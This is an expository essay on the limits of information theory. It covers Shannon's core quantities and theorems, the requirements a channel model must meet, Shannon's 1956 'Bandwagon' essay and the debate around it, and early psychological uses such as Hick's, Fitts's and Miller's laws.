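# How information theory is misapplied to claims about AI and social behaviour

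## What the formulas mean and what a channel model must specify

Information theory is the branch of mathematics that measures how unpredictable a source of messages is and how fast its messages can travel over an unreliable medium. Claude Shannon founded the field with *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), which came out of engineering work on telegraph, telephone and radio links. Its unit, the bit, is the information in one choice between two equally likely alternatives. Data compression and mobile networks depend on the theory. Psychologists, economists, social scientists and AI researchers have also used its quantities, sometimes with excellent results and sometimes for claims that the mathematics does not support. Shannon was already criticising this kind of misuse in print by 1956.

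Misapplications of information theory tend to use its formulas where the theorems behind them don't apply. Anyone can compute −Σ p log p for anything with a list of probabilities, such as a voter's moods, a chess program's moves or an AI system's values. But the formula matters because of theorems about codes, which hold only under certain conditions. Where those conditions fail, the formula still gives a number in bits, but we can no longer infer from it what anyone can or cannot do.

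### The five parts of a communication system

Shannon studied how to reproduce at one place a message selected at another. An information source produces the message. A transmitter, which textbooks now call the encoder, converts it into a signal. The channel carries the signal, and noise alters it. A receiver, now usually called the decoder, reconstructs the message from the received signal and passes it to the destination, the person or machine it is meant for.

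A real application must specify the source, channel, decoder and destination. The source needs a list of possible messages and a probability for each, because engineers must build a system that can handle any message on the list. The channel needs a fixed rule p(y|x), the probability of receiving y when x is sent, which describes the noise. The decoder must be designed for both the code and this rule. What counts as an error depends on the destination.

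The encoder is the part most likely to be missing outside engineering, because someone must be able to design it. Polyanskiy and Wu (2023) observe in their graduate textbook *Information Theory* that communication and statistics both start from a conditional distribution of Y given X, but differ in who controls X. A communication engineer picks a small set of inputs that noise will not easily confuse, while a statistician takes X as the problem supplies it. A doctor reading an X-ray is in the statistician's position, because the doctor can't change diseases to make them easier to tell apart on the image. Mutual information still makes sense in that case, but capacity may not, because it assumes the best possible choice of inputs.

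### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

Entropy is the average unpredictability of a random variable:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2 and in nats when they are natural. Shannon gives the example of a source that emits the letters A, B, C and D independently, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Its entropy is 7/4 bits per letter. A code that writes A as 0, B as 10, C as 110 and D as 111 uses an average of 7/4 binary digits per letter, and no code that recovers every message can average fewer. This limit on compression is the operational meaning of entropy, which is what a theorem lets someone do with the quantity.

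Shannon also proved that, apart from the choice of unit, only one formula satisfies three reasonable demands on a measure of uncertainty. Writers often cite that proof to justify using entropy in a new field, but Shannon did not rely on it, writing that "the real justification of these definitions, however, will reside in their implications." Polyanskiy and Wu likewise argue that the measure prevailed because it answered precise questions about the best rates of compression and transmission.

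Mutual information is how much knowing one variable reduces the entropy of another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (Chodrow, 2019) illustrates this with playing cards. The suit of a random card has an entropy of 2 bits. Learning the card's colour leaves two possible suits, so 1 bit of uncertainty remains and the colour carries 1 bit of information about the suit. Learning that the card is a seven gives no information about the suit. Mutual information is symmetric, and it is zero only when the two variables are independent.

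Channel capacity is the largest mutual information that any distribution of inputs can achieve over a given channel:

C = max over p(x) of I(X;Y)

Consider a line that carries zeros and ones and flips each with probability 0.1, independently. A first guess would put its capacity at 0.9 bits per use, because nine symbols in ten arrive intact. The guess is wrong because the recipient does not know which ones are intact. For a channel that treats all its symbols alike, as this one does, Shannon's formula is the logarithm of the number of output symbols minus the entropy of the noise. Two symbols give 1 bit, and the noise has entropy

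H(0.1) = −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47

so the capacity is 1 − H(0.1), about 0.53 bits per use. Shannon's own worked line makes one error in a hundred at 1,000 symbols a second, and there the rate comes to 919 bits per second where simple subtraction would suggest 990. If the line flips half its symbols, 500 in every 1,000 still arrive correct, by luck, and the capacity is zero; tossing a coin at the far end would do as well. A line that flips every symbol has a capacity of one full bit, since the decoder only has to flip them back.

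### What the coding theorem promises

On a line that flips one digit in ten, sending each digit three times and taking a majority vote cuts errors from 10% to 2.8%. Sending it five times cuts them below 1%. But the rate falls to a third and then a fifth of a bit per use, and it approaches zero as more repetition makes errors rarer. Shannon proved that other codes can make errors as rare as desired at any fixed rate below the channel's capacity, C. No code can do this at a rate above C, where the excess remains as uncertainty at the receiver.

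The proof shows that good codes exist but doesn't construct one. The average error over randomly chosen codes is small, so at least one code must do at least as well as the average. The proof also relies on long blocks, so that the noise in each block is close to its average behaviour. The sender therefore has to wait for many digits before encoding, and the decoder has to wait for the whole block.

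Short blocks cost a good deal. *Channel Coding Toward 6G* (2024), a survey of codes for mobile networks, notes that the gap to capacity widens as blocks shrink. The standard approximation, which appears in *Performance Analysis of Multiple-Antenna Ambient Backscatter Systems at Finite Blocklengths* (2022), puts the best rate for n uses and a failure probability ε at

R(n, ε) ≈ C − √(V/n) · Q⁻¹(ε)

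V, the dispersion, measures how much the channel's behaviour fluctuates, and Q⁻¹(ε) is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the tolerated failure rate. For the one-in-ten line, V is about 0.90. If one block in a thousand may fail, blocks of 10,000 uses allow about 0.50 bits per use, blocks of 1,000 about 0.44, and blocks of 100 roughly a quarter of a bit. For a block of ten, the formula returns a negative number because the approximation no longer works at that length. Someone who uses the line once, without a code, has a one-in-ten chance of getting the wrong digit, and the capacity of 0.53 bits per use doesn't describe that case.

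### Distances between distributions

KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) is the expected extra code length from using the wrong distribution. If p is the truth and q the belief,

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)]

Suppose someone builds a code for the suits of a full deck, using 2 bits per card, but the deck no longer has any black cards. One bit per card would now be enough, so the code wastes 1 bit per card, and D(p‖q) = 1. Chodrow gives a second operational meaning: the chance that a full deck would produce the observed record shrinks exponentially with the number of draws, at a rate set by the divergence. After 100 cards, that chance is about 10⁻³⁰.

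KL divergence is asymmetric. If someone believes a deck is all red but it contains black cards, the divergence is infinite, because their code has no code word for a black card. Mutual information is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of X and Y and the one they would have if they were independent. A language model's average surprise per token (a word or piece of a word) is the entropy of the text plus the divergence of the model's predictions from the true distribution, and perplexity is the exponential of that average.

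The Fisher information metric is a proper distance between nearby distributions, and the starting point of information geometry. For a family p(x|θ) with adjustable parameters θ, its entries are

g_ij(θ) = E[∂_i log p(x|θ) · ∂_j log p(x|θ)]

and a small step dθ has squared length Σ g_ij dθ_i dθ_j. For small steps the KL divergence, in nats, is half this squared length. A coin that lands heads with probability θ has g = 1/(θ(1−θ)), which is 4 for a fair coin and about 101 for a coin that shows heads once in a hundred throws. A shift of one percentage point is therefore a much longer step for the lopsided coin.

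The theorem behind it is one of the variance bounds that Polyanskiy and Wu count among the classical results of statistics. After n observations, no estimate that is right on average can have a variance below 1/(ng). With a hundred throws, the standard error is about 0.05 for a nearly fair coin and about 0.01 for the lopsided one. So the distance measures how easily data can distinguish two distributions, not whether the difference matters to anybody.

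### Two inequalities

Most of the impossibility arguments that people build from information theory use one of two results.

The data processing inequality concerns a chain X → Y → Z, in which Z depends on X only through Y. It states that

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

The information that Y and Z jointly carry about X equals both I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z) and I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y). The last term is zero because Z adds nothing once Y is known, and I(X;Y|Z) cannot be negative, so I(X;Z) cannot exceed I(X;Y). For example, if a relay takes the output of the one-in-ten line and forwards it over a second such line, a digit arrives wrong 18% of the time, and the information about the original falls from 0.53 bits to 0.32.

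The inequality assumes that Z gets information about X only through the chain. If the relay can also consult the original message, a dictionary, or a sensor pointed at the same event, then Z has another route to X and the inequality in this form does not apply. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019) gives a version for cases where the decoder chooses its questions as it goes. In those cases, the right-hand side has to include the questions as well as the answers. The inequality also applies only to the X that has been specified, and a step that loses information about one variable may lose none about another.

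Fano's inequality turns leftover uncertainty into a minimum error rate. If V takes one of M values, V̂ is a guess, and P is the probability that the guess is wrong, then

H(V|V̂) ≤ H(P) + P log(M − 1)

where H(P) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability P. When all M values are equally likely, this gives a simpler and slightly weaker form, in bits:

P ≥ 1 − (I(V;V̂) + 1)/log₂ M

Fano's inequality gives only a lower bound on the error rate, and the actual rate can be much higher. Suppose that V is one of 1,024 equally likely files and that the guess carries 4 bits about it. The error rate is then at least 1 − 5/10, or one half. A guess that is right half the time, and otherwise names a random wrong file, carries almost exactly 4 bits and meets this bound. A guess based on correct answers to four yes-or-no questions can also carry 4 bits, but it is wrong more than 98% of the time,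 because the sixteen possible sets of answers can single out at most sixteen files.

The simple form of Fano's inequality requires equally likely values, and it is useless when there are only two, because the bound is then zero or negative. Scarlett and Cevher recommend the full inequality for that case. Given 0.53 bits of information about one fair binary digit, the full inequality gives an error probability of at least 10%, which is the noisy line's error rate.

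### What the quantities leave out

Meaning is the best-known omission, and a deliberate one. Shannon called the semantic aspects of communication "irrelevant to the engineering problem". Weaver, in *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver's Introduction*, put it more bluntly: a message heavy with meaning and a piece of pure nonsense can be equal as regards information. Let the four-letter source be a weather station where A stands for calm and D for hurricane, then exchange the two. The coast now has hurricanes half the time, and the entropy is still 7/4 bits. Any relabelling of the outcomes leaves it unchanged, whatever they are worth to the people who live with them. Weaver did add that the engineering side need not be irrelevant to meaning, and that is fair, since a message that never arrives cannot mean much to anyone. (For continuous quantities even the invariance goes. Recording a length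 in centimetres rather than metres adds log₂ 100, about 6.6 bits, to the continuous version of entropy, which can also be negative.)

Entropy is also a property of a probability distribution, not of a single object. A computer that prints the digits of π can produce only one sequence, so as a source it has zero entropy. Shannon noted that an engineer may choose to ignore this and build a line that can carry any sequence of digits, which requires log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits per digit. Both figures are correct, for different sets of possible messages. So "the entropy of this essay" or "of this model" has no value until someone specifies the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string, applies to single objects, but it is a different quantity, and no program can compute it for every string.

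The theory also assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) show why this matters using pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses. (Cryptographers believe that such programs exist, though nobody has proved it.) If a generator turns a seed of k bits into an output of n bits, the entropy of the output is still k. But Finzi and colleagues prove that the unpredictable content is close to n for an observer limited to polynomial time, which is roughly any practical amount of computation. With a 256-bit seed and a million-bit output, the unpredictable content for this observer is about 4,000 times the entropy.

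Limited data have a similar effect. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) point out in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* that mutual information is an upper limit on what someone who already knows the true distribution can extract. Their example is BERT, a language model that converts sentences into lists of numbers. By the data processing inequality, those numbers hold no more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence does, but a learner with a moderate number of examples can learn much more about the grammar from the numbers than from the sentences. With very few examples, using the numbers can give worse results than ignoring them. The inequality holds in every case, but it does not describe how much a learner with limited data can extract.

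Capacity is an upper bound on communication and does not guarantee performance at a task. Someone who learns the face value of every card receives log₂ 13, or about 3.7 bits, each time but still guesses the suit correctly only one time in four. Fano's inequality shows that too little information can rule out reliable success, but plenty of information does not guarantee it, because the bits may concern the wrong thing or the recipient may not know how to use them.

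### Requirements for a valid channel model

A channel model describes a real process by naming its inputs, its outputs, its noise and how often it runs. A figure in bits can support a claim about that process only if the model specifies all four.

1. Name the variables. State what X and Y are, which values each can take, and who or what chooses X. If nobody can choose the inputs or agree on a code with the decoder, report mutual information for the inputs that actually occur and leave capacity alone.

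2. Give the distribution, or say how you estimated it and from how much data. Mutual information depends on the whole joint distribution, which is hard to measure well. Chodrow warns that data may not separate a mutual information of one millionth from zero.

3. Show that the noise is stable, or model the way it changes. An average error rate is not enough. Shannon describes a line that damages at most one symbol in each block of seven, with all eight possibilities equally likely; one symbol in eight arrives wrong, and the capacity is 4/7, about 0.57 bits per use. A line that flips one symbol in eight independently has a capacity of only 0.46. The source needs a similar check. Shannon generally assumes that one long record is typical of everything the source might do, and this fails for a source that picks one of two machines at the start and runs it for ever.

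4. State the number of uses. At 0.53 bits per use, ten uses supply at most about 5 bits and ten thousand at most about 5,300. The number also determines whether long codes are possible at all.

5. Cite the theorem that connects the quantity to the claim. The coding theorem covers reliable transmission by people who can design a code. Fano's inequality covers the error rate of a guess, and Fisher information the precision of an estimate. For some statistical questions the right measure is not one of Shannon's, and Polyanskiy and Wu devote much of their book to the alternatives. A claim about welfare, intelligence or safety needs a theorem of its own, or else evidence that would stand up without the formula.

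## Shannon's "Bandwagon" essay and the dispute around it

People have argued about how far information theory applies for almost as long as the theory has existed. Shannon's 1948 paper came out as a book in 1949, with an essay by Warren Weaver, a mathematician who directed the Rockefeller Foundation's funding of the natural sciences. Weaver thought the theory could be useful to anyone who studied how people affect one another.

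### Weaver's three levels

Weaver (1949), in *Recent Contributions to The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, divided the problems of communication into three levels. Level A, the technical problem, is how accurately the symbols arrive. Level B, the semantic problem, is how precisely they convey the intended meaning. Level C, the effectiveness problem, is whether the meaning changes the receiver's conduct as the sender wished. Weaver counted everything by which one mind may affect another as communication, including ballet, so level C covers much of social life.

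Weaver granted that Shannon's theory applied in the first instance only to level A. But he argued that any limit at level A also binds the other two, because meaning has to travel in symbols. This is fair, but meaning can survive errors in the symbols. As Weaver's own essay points out, English is about half redundant, so readers correct misspellings with little trouble. Perfect transmission also doesn't guarantee understanding. Weaver imagined someone asking in Polish, "Do you understand me?" and another person answering in Japanese, "Yes, I do."

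Weaver relied on analogy for his bolder claim that the theory of level A is, to a large extent, also a theory of levels B and C. He proposed adding a box for "semantic noise" to Shannon's diagram, and another for a "semantic receiver" that would fit the message to its audience, but he gave no probability rule for either. He also suggested that an audience has a capacity, and that a speaker who exceeds it causes general confusion rather than just wasting the surplus.

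Overloading a channel confuses the whole message only if the sender picks a code meant to carry all of it. With 8,000 bits to deliver in 10,000 uses of the line that flips one digit in ten, a sender can get about 5,000 across almost without error and leave the other 3,000 unsent, an option Shannon pointed out in 1948. Overloaded audiences may get confused or stop listening, and the coding theorem gives no reason to expect one rather than the other.

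Weaver hedged much of this. He concluded only that Shannon's analysis had cleared the air, so that people were now ready for a real theory of meaning, and he did not claim to have one.

### The rush into other fields

Researchers in other fields took an early interest in information theory. The Macy conferences on cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, met from 1946 to 1953, and the anthropologist Margaret Mead helped edit their transactions. At the University of Illinois, Henry Quastler organised a conference on information theory in biology. Information Philosopher, a website on the history of the idea, records that the contributors estimated the information content of a crystal, a protein, a bacterial cell and a human being, excluding the contents of memory, which were unknown. The estimate for a cell depends on which other arrangements of its molecules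 they counted as possible.

By 1953 a bibliography of information theory had some 800 entries, and *Fortune* magazine ran a feature comparing the theory with relativity and quantum mechanics. In *TMI*, a chapter of their biography of Shannon, Jimmy Soni and Rob Goodman report that he praised the magazine's draft but asked for a more modest opening, since communication theory was "not in the same league". They also mention a paper that proposed studying birdsong through information theory, on the grounds that birds have to communicate in noise. They add that invoking the theory was often a shortcut to research money.

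The word "entropy" made the theory seem deeper. Weaver wrote that anyone who met it in communication theory had a right to be excited. The editor of the 1953 Russian translation of Shannon's text, however, put the word in quotation marks and told readers that it resembled physical entropy only in its formulas. According to Monoskop's bibliography of information theory, he also removed the word "information" from the text. In 1955, three Soviet specialists in military computing instead defined information broadly, to include all sorts of external data that a system can receive.

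The editor was too dismissive about physics. Rapoport (1969) explained in *The Impact of Cybernetics Ideas on Psychology* that a formula converts bits to physical entropy. Using one bit to change a physical system increases entropy elsewhere by about 10⁻¹⁶ ergs per degree. (Physicists now usually attribute this increase to erasing the bit.) Nobody has a comparable formula for the entropy of a population's opinions, so the connection to physics does not support claims about them.

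John Pierce, who worked with Shannon at Bell Labs, judged in *The Early Days of Information Theory* (1973) that most papers published on information theory through 1950 were irrelevant to Shannon's work. He had been harsher in a 1961 textbook, where he wrote that much of what he had read in psychology attached new terms to old, vague ideas, apparently in the hope that the ideas would become clearer "by a sort of sympathetic magic" (quoted in Mind Hacks, *information theory and psychology*, 2016).

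In December 1955 Louis de Rosa, who chaired the information theory group of the Institute of Radio Engineers, published an editorial titled "In Which Fields Do We Graze?" He asked whether the group should extend its interests to management, biology, psychology and linguistics or concentrate on communication by wire and radio.

### What Shannon wrote

Shannon replied in March 1956 with a one-page essay, "The Bandwagon". He attributed information theory's popularity partly to its novelty and partly to its links with fashionable subjects such as computers and automation. He wrote that it had "perhaps been ballooned to an importance beyond its actual accomplishments", and he found the attention pleasant but dangerous. He argued that the theory was no cure-all for communication engineers, and even less so for anyone else. If people expected too much of it, the subject's prosperity could collapse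 overnight once they realised that words like information, entropy and redundancy did not solve all their problems.

He then told people in other fields that the theory's main results are aimed in a very specific direction, one "not necessarily relevant" to psychology, economics and other social sciences. At its core, the theory is a strictly deductive branch of mathematics. This is the most important step in the essay, because deduction alone cannot show that a person or a market meets the theory's assumptions.

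Shannon's example was the ideal decoder, which chooses the most probable message given what it has received. If people sometimes act like one, he wrote, "this is an experimental and not a mathematical fact", and researchers must test it in a wide variety of situations. Suppose a speaker says "yes" nine times in ten, and a bad line turns one answer in five into its opposite. When "no" arrives, the speaker is more than twice as likely to have said "yes" as "no" (0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, against 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08). An ideal decoder therefore answers "yes" every time and is wrong in 10% of cases, while a listener who accepts each word as heard is wrong in 20%. These error rates follow from the assumptions, but only an experiment can show which of the two a human listener resembles, and the result for one-word answers might not hold for conversation.

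Many people in other fields were only translating information theory's words into their own subjects. Shannon asked them instead to form hypotheses and test them by experiment, a process he called slow and tedious. In the same passage, he said he believed that many of the theory's concepts would prove useful in these fields, and that some results were already quite promising.

Shannon ends the essay by addressing the engineers in his own field. He says that information theory has been sold, "if not oversold", and that its experts need to hold their own work to a high standard. He wants research rather than exposition, and prefers a few first-rate papers to many half-finished ones.

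### Did Shannon forbid these uses?

Many people remember only the essay's warnings. Noll (2016), in *Claude E. Shannon*, quotes three phrases about information theory's ballooning importance, its doubtful relevance to social science and its overselling, but leaves out Shannon's hope. According to Monoskop's summary, Shannon wanted to keep information theory an engineering problem. Soni and Goodman quote the hopeful sentence but still conclude that Shannon was trying to show that the theory could remain meaningful only within its proper bounds.

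That is stronger than what Shannon wrote. "Not necessarily relevant" leaves the matter open, and he would hardly have told psychologists how to proceed if he had wanted to keep them out. He set a condition for using the theory elsewhere and expected some people to meet it.

The stricter reading has some support outside the essay. Shannon's wife, Betty, recalled that he "got a little irritated" with the way people were pulling the theory around. Robert Fano, a colleague at MIT, said that neither he nor Shannon liked the name "information theory", because the subject was the transmission of information, not information itself. Shannon was optimistic about other fields but evidently did not think highly of most of what they were publishing. The essay names no bad papers and does not identify the promising results, so both enthusiasts and sceptics have been able to claim his support.

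### Wiener, Elias and Rapoport

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, answered three months later in the same journal. In *What is information theory?* (1956), he asked his colleagues to return to "the general statistical concept of communication" that the theory had come from, and objected to making the measure of information the single dominant idea.

Wiener could speak about the subject's origins with some authority. His wartime report on prediction and on filtering signals out of noise treated communication as a statistical problem, and Shannon credited it in his 1948 paper as the first clear formulation of that approach. For Wiener, a broad scope therefore meant applying the whole statistical theory to a new field, including the methods for predicting how a quantity will change. He and Shannon disagreed about the subject's boundaries, but neither would have given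 much encouragement to a psychologist who borrowed only the entropy formula.

Peter Elias, another MIT information theorist, complained in the satirical *Two famous papers* (1958) that different authors kept writing the same two papers. He gave one the generic title "Information Theory, Photosynthesis and Religion". Its author, an engineer or physicist, discovers that the vocabulary of information theory closely resembles that of psychology, or genetics, or business organisation. Believing he has put psychology on a scientific footing for the first time, he leaves psychologists to fill in the details, without learning what they already know or which problems they consider central. Elias suggested that such an author find a competent psychologist and that the two spend several years learning from each other, though he joked that the author might then get caught up in problems that were merely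 important and unsolved.

The other paper is pure engineering, and people who cite Elias against outsiders tend to forget it. It starts from a radar problem that is interesting because it is nonlinear, substitutes an unrelated linear problem without saying so, and solves that one with great technical skill. In every case of practical interest, the answer agrees with what Wiener and others had found years before. The mathematics is correct and the author understands it, but it addresses a different problem from the one in the introduction, which a reviewer who checks only the proofs will miss.

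In 1969 the mathematical psychologist Anatol Rapoport looked back on what had happened when researchers followed Shannon's advice. Psychologists had long known that people take longer to respond as the number of possible signals grows, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of that number. Shannon's measure led to the more precise hypothesis that reaction time depends only on the average uncertainty, whether this comes from the number of signals, their probabilities or the links between them. Early experiments were encouraging. But mathematicians, including Rapoport, then showed that quite different models fitted the data as well or better, and later experiments suggested that reaction time depended on whether a signal had just been repeated.

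Rapoport blamed the disappointment on hasty and superficial borrowing, but he thought psychology had gained from it. The ideas had opened new lines of research, and the failures had made psychologists more critical. Some were critical already, such as Lee Cronbach, who warned against careless use of the measures in 1955, just before George Miller's paper on the limits of human judgement. Rapoport's verdict seems fair for the work on reaction times, where the hypothesis was specific enough to be proved wrong. It is harder to see what anyone learned from the papers Elias was mocking, because they contained nothing to test.

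### Is the theory silent about meaning?

The philosophers Rudolf Carnap and Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had meanwhile tried to supply what Weaver said people were ready for. Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952), in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*, accepted that communication theory deliberately neglects what symbols stand for, and built a separate theory for statements, which they thought would suit psychology better. They measured a statement by what it rules out. If m is the total logical probability of the situations in which the statement is true, its information is

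inf = −log₂ m

In Carnap and Bar-Hillel's theory, if a card is drawn from a full deck, "it is red" carries 1 bit, "it is the seven of hearts" carries 5.7, and "it is red or it is not" carries none. They use Shannon's logarithm, but apply it to the logical probability of a statement rather than the probability that a source sends it. A machine that always prints "it is the seven of hearts" therefore has zero entropy as a source, though the statement still carries 5.7 bits in their sense. The theory is awkward because it assigns infinite information to a contradiction, which rules out everything, and because somebody has to choose the logical probabilities.

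Their view that Shannon's theory deals with quantities and a different theory must deal with content became the usual one in philosophy. Some philosophers now reject it. Isaac (2018) calls it "lore" that Shannon's theory offers no means of analysing content. Mann (2023), in *The relevance of communication theory for theories of representation*, argues that philosophers have misread Shannon's remark that meaning is irrelevant to the engineering problem. On Mann's reading, Shannon was talking about the messages that a source produces, but later writers, including Fred Dretske and Daniel Dennett, applied the remark to the signals that encode those messages.

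Suppose a sender reports three coin tosses, heads, tails, heads, as 101. The decoder can reconstruct the tosses only because 101 stands for them, so Mann argues that the signal has content, even though the engineer doesn't care whether the tosses mean anything to anyone. He points out that engineers talk this way themselves. Shannon wrote that dots and dashes represent letters in telegraphy, and a standard textbook explains entropy as the number of bits needed to describe a source.

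An engineer's choice of verb is weak evidence for a theory of meaning, and Mann allows other readings. His argument from the theorems is better. Mutual information measures any correlation, so it does not distinguish a bee's dance, which evolved to tell other bees where food is, from the position of the sun, which bees merely use to navigate. The coding theorem depends on that distinction, because it applies only where a sender can shape the signal to suit the channel. A critic may reply that encoding just swaps one set of symbols for another. Mann agrees that swapping symbols creates no content, but says the content comes from designing the sender and the receiver to work together.

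Separating the formulas from the system they describe resolves much of the disagreement. Swapping 0 and 1 throughout the code book makes 101 stand for tails, heads, tails, but it changes none of the figures in bits if the line flips both digits equally often. The usual view is therefore right about the quantities, but a full description of the system also includes what each signal stands for, as Mann argues.

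Mann recovers little content, however. If two generals have agreed that heads, tails, heads means "retreat", the code transmits only the sequence and their agreement supplies the meaning, so Weaver's level B remains mostly unaddressed. Mann does note that the source need not produce symbols. Its outcomes could be military manoeuvres, and a cost function could score the receiver's response to each one. A weather service could then assign a much higher cost to mistaking a hurricane for a calm day than to the reverse, and an engineer could look for the code with the lowest expected cost, but the engineer would still have to ask the people on the coast what those costs are.

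## Psychology: people treated as communication channels

Psychologists started treating people as channels within a few years of Shannon's paper, and they ran the kind of experiments he later asked for. They took the stimulus as the input, the response as the output and a person's mistakes as the noise. George Miller was one of a few psychologists who worked with engineers. In *Information Measurement*, he joked that this group was making "considerable fuss" and using terms like "channel capacity" in surprising contexts. Economists and AI researchers later borrowed the idea of limited human capacity.

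### Hick's lamps

In 1952 the British psychologist W. E. Hick set up ten lamps and ten keys, one key for each finger. The lamps lit in random order, and participants pressed the matching key as fast as they could. Hick varied the number of lamps in use, n, and found that reaction time grew with its logarithm:

RT = b log₂(n + 1)

The extra 1 allows for uncertainty about whether any lamp is about to light. People gained about 5 bits per second, so b is about 0.2 seconds. Reactions should therefore take roughly 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 seconds with one, three and seven lamps.

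Hick also asked people to hurry through the ten-lamp task and accept some mistakes. Each response then carried less information but took less time, and the rate stayed near 5 bits per second. This is better evidence that people behave like a channel than the logarithmic rise in reaction time is, because a fixed information rate predicts this tradeoff between speed and accuracy.

But a steady rate is not necessarily a capacity. Laming (2010), in *Statistical Information and Uncertainty*, points out that deriving Hick's law from Shannon's theory requires people to work at or near their maximum rate. He adds that the argument for such a limit needs assumptions that don't match the experiment. In Shannon's theory a sender can store many signals and encode them together, but Hick's participants answered each lamp as it lit, and people are not good at storing signals while new ones arrive. Laming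 reproduces results from Wayne Kirchner, who in 1958 had people respond to a light shown one, two or three places earlier in a sequence. Students were right 98.8% of the time at one place back, 92.9% at two and 69.8% at three.

The law also depends on how the signal relates to the response. J. A. Leonard reported in 1959 that when the signal was a vibration under the finger that had to respond, reaction times barely rose between two alternatives and eight, even though the uncertainty tripled from 1 bit to 3.

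Response time can also grow roughly logarithmically without a communication channel. Suppose the brain checks all n lamps at once, each check takes a random time, and the response must wait for the slowest. If the times are independent and exponentially distributed with mean t, the average wait is t(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n). Going from four lamps to eight adds 0.63t, and going from eight to sixteen adds 0.66t. This pattern would be hard to tell from Hick's law in a noisy experiment.

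### Fitts's targets

Paul Fitts applied the theory to movement in 1954. Sixteen participants tapped a stylus back and forth between two metal plates as fast as they could without missing. Fitts varied the distance A between the plates from 2 to 16 inches, and their width W from a quarter of an inch to 2 inches. His law now usually takes the form

movement time = a + b log₂(2A/W)

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. Fitts called the logarithm the index of difficulty and measured it in bits. The easiest condition scored 1 bit and took about 0.18 seconds per tap, while the hardest scored 7 bits and took about 0.73. Participants also moved discs and pins, and their best performances came to 10 to 12 bits per second.

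It's hard to say what message these bits measure. Fitts treated the distance as a signal and the width of the target as tolerable noise, by analogy with Shannon's formula for a noisy radio link. But the participant always knows that the next tap goes to the other plate, so the sequence of targets has zero entropy. In 1963, Edward Crossman and Peter Goodeve derived the same law by assuming that the hand makes a series of corrections, each of which removes a fixed fraction of the remaining distance. If each correction halves the distance, a hand that starts 16 inches from the centre of a quarter-inch-wide target needs seven corrections to come within an eighth of an inch of it. Fitts's formula gives the same number, since log₂(2 × 16/0.25) = 7.

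The law works well whichever derivation is right, and engineers still use it to compare pointing devices. In 2026, *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reported 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second for the mouse and 0.3 to 0.5 for the brain-computer interface. Movement times gave the same ranking, so the comparison does not depend on treating the hand as a communication channel.

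### Miller's two limits

Miller's 1956 paper, "The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two", brought together two kinds of experiment that seemed to show the same limit. One was absolute judgement, in which people are given one stimulus at a time and say which it is. Listeners rarely confused two or three tones of different pitch, but they made more and more mistakes as the number rose from five to fourteen. The mutual information between tone and answer levelled off at about 2.5 bits, equivalent to identifying about six tones perfectly. Other experiments gave 2.3 bits for loudness, 1.9 for saltiness and 3.25 for the position of a pointer on a line.

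These figures come from tables of stimuli and responses. Laming prints such a table for ten loudness levels, 2 decibels apart. Of the 1,720 judgements, 898 are correct, and all but eight of the mistakes are off by one or two levels. Applying the formula for mutual information to the table gives about 1.65 bits out of a possible 3.3, equivalent to identifying about three levels perfectly.

Miller's figure of 2.5 bits may describe judgements of pitch, but it isn't the capacity of a person, even though a curve that levels off as the input grows looks like a channel reaching capacity. The figure is a number of bits per judgement, however long the judgement takes, and it depends heavily on the stimulus. People conveyed 4.6 bits about the position of a dot in a square, and about 7.2 bits about tones that varied in six ways at once.

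The other kind of experiment measured memory span, the longest list that someone can repeat after hearing it once. If memory held a fixed number of bits, people would remember far fewer words than digits, because each word on a long list carries more information. Miller's figures were roughly these:

| Material | Typical span | Bits per item | Bits in the span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary digits | 9 | 1 | 9 |
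| Decimal digits | 8 | 3.3 | 27 |
| Words from a list of 1,000 | 5 | 10 | 50 |

The number of bits rises more than fivefold down the table, while the number of items falls by less than half. A memory limited to 27 bits would hold 27 binary digits but not quite three words. Miller concluded that memory span is limited to a roughly constant number of items, which he called chunks.

People can make chunks bigger with practice. Sidney Smith taught himself to rename each group of five binary digits as a single number, and could then repeat about 40 digits in a row. The renaming is reversible, so the list still contained 40 bits, but Smith had to remember only eight items. A memory limit expressed in bits therefore cannot explain the improvement.

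### Why the programme faded

Lee Cronbach, known for his work on psychological testing, warned in 1955 against "non-rational" uses of information measures. He complained that psychologists adopted Shannon's measure because it was available, without showing that the reasoning behind it suited their problem. Laming makes this complaint more concrete by listing four conditions: the question is about the space of possible messages rather than anyone's certainty; the receiver knows the probabilities of the source; messages are infinitely long, with unlimited storage before the decision; and all errors matter equally.

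Most experiments fail several of these. Participants often don't know the probabilities and have to learn them during the experiment. They also respond one trial at a time, and each response tends to depend on the previous trial. Laming thinks these effects most need study, and warns that pooling data from all the trials hides them.

Duncan Luce, a mathematical psychologist who had worked with information theory in the 1950s, centred his own account on the requirement that all errors matter equally. In "Whatever Happened to Information Theory in Psychology?" (2003), he wrote that after an early fad, little of the theory was left in psychology beyond the word "bit". He thought the theory and psychology were incompatible because Shannon's theory treats the possible signals as interchangeable labels. That suits an engineer, but psychologists' stimuli have structure. For example, tones are higher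 or lower, and some colours look alike.

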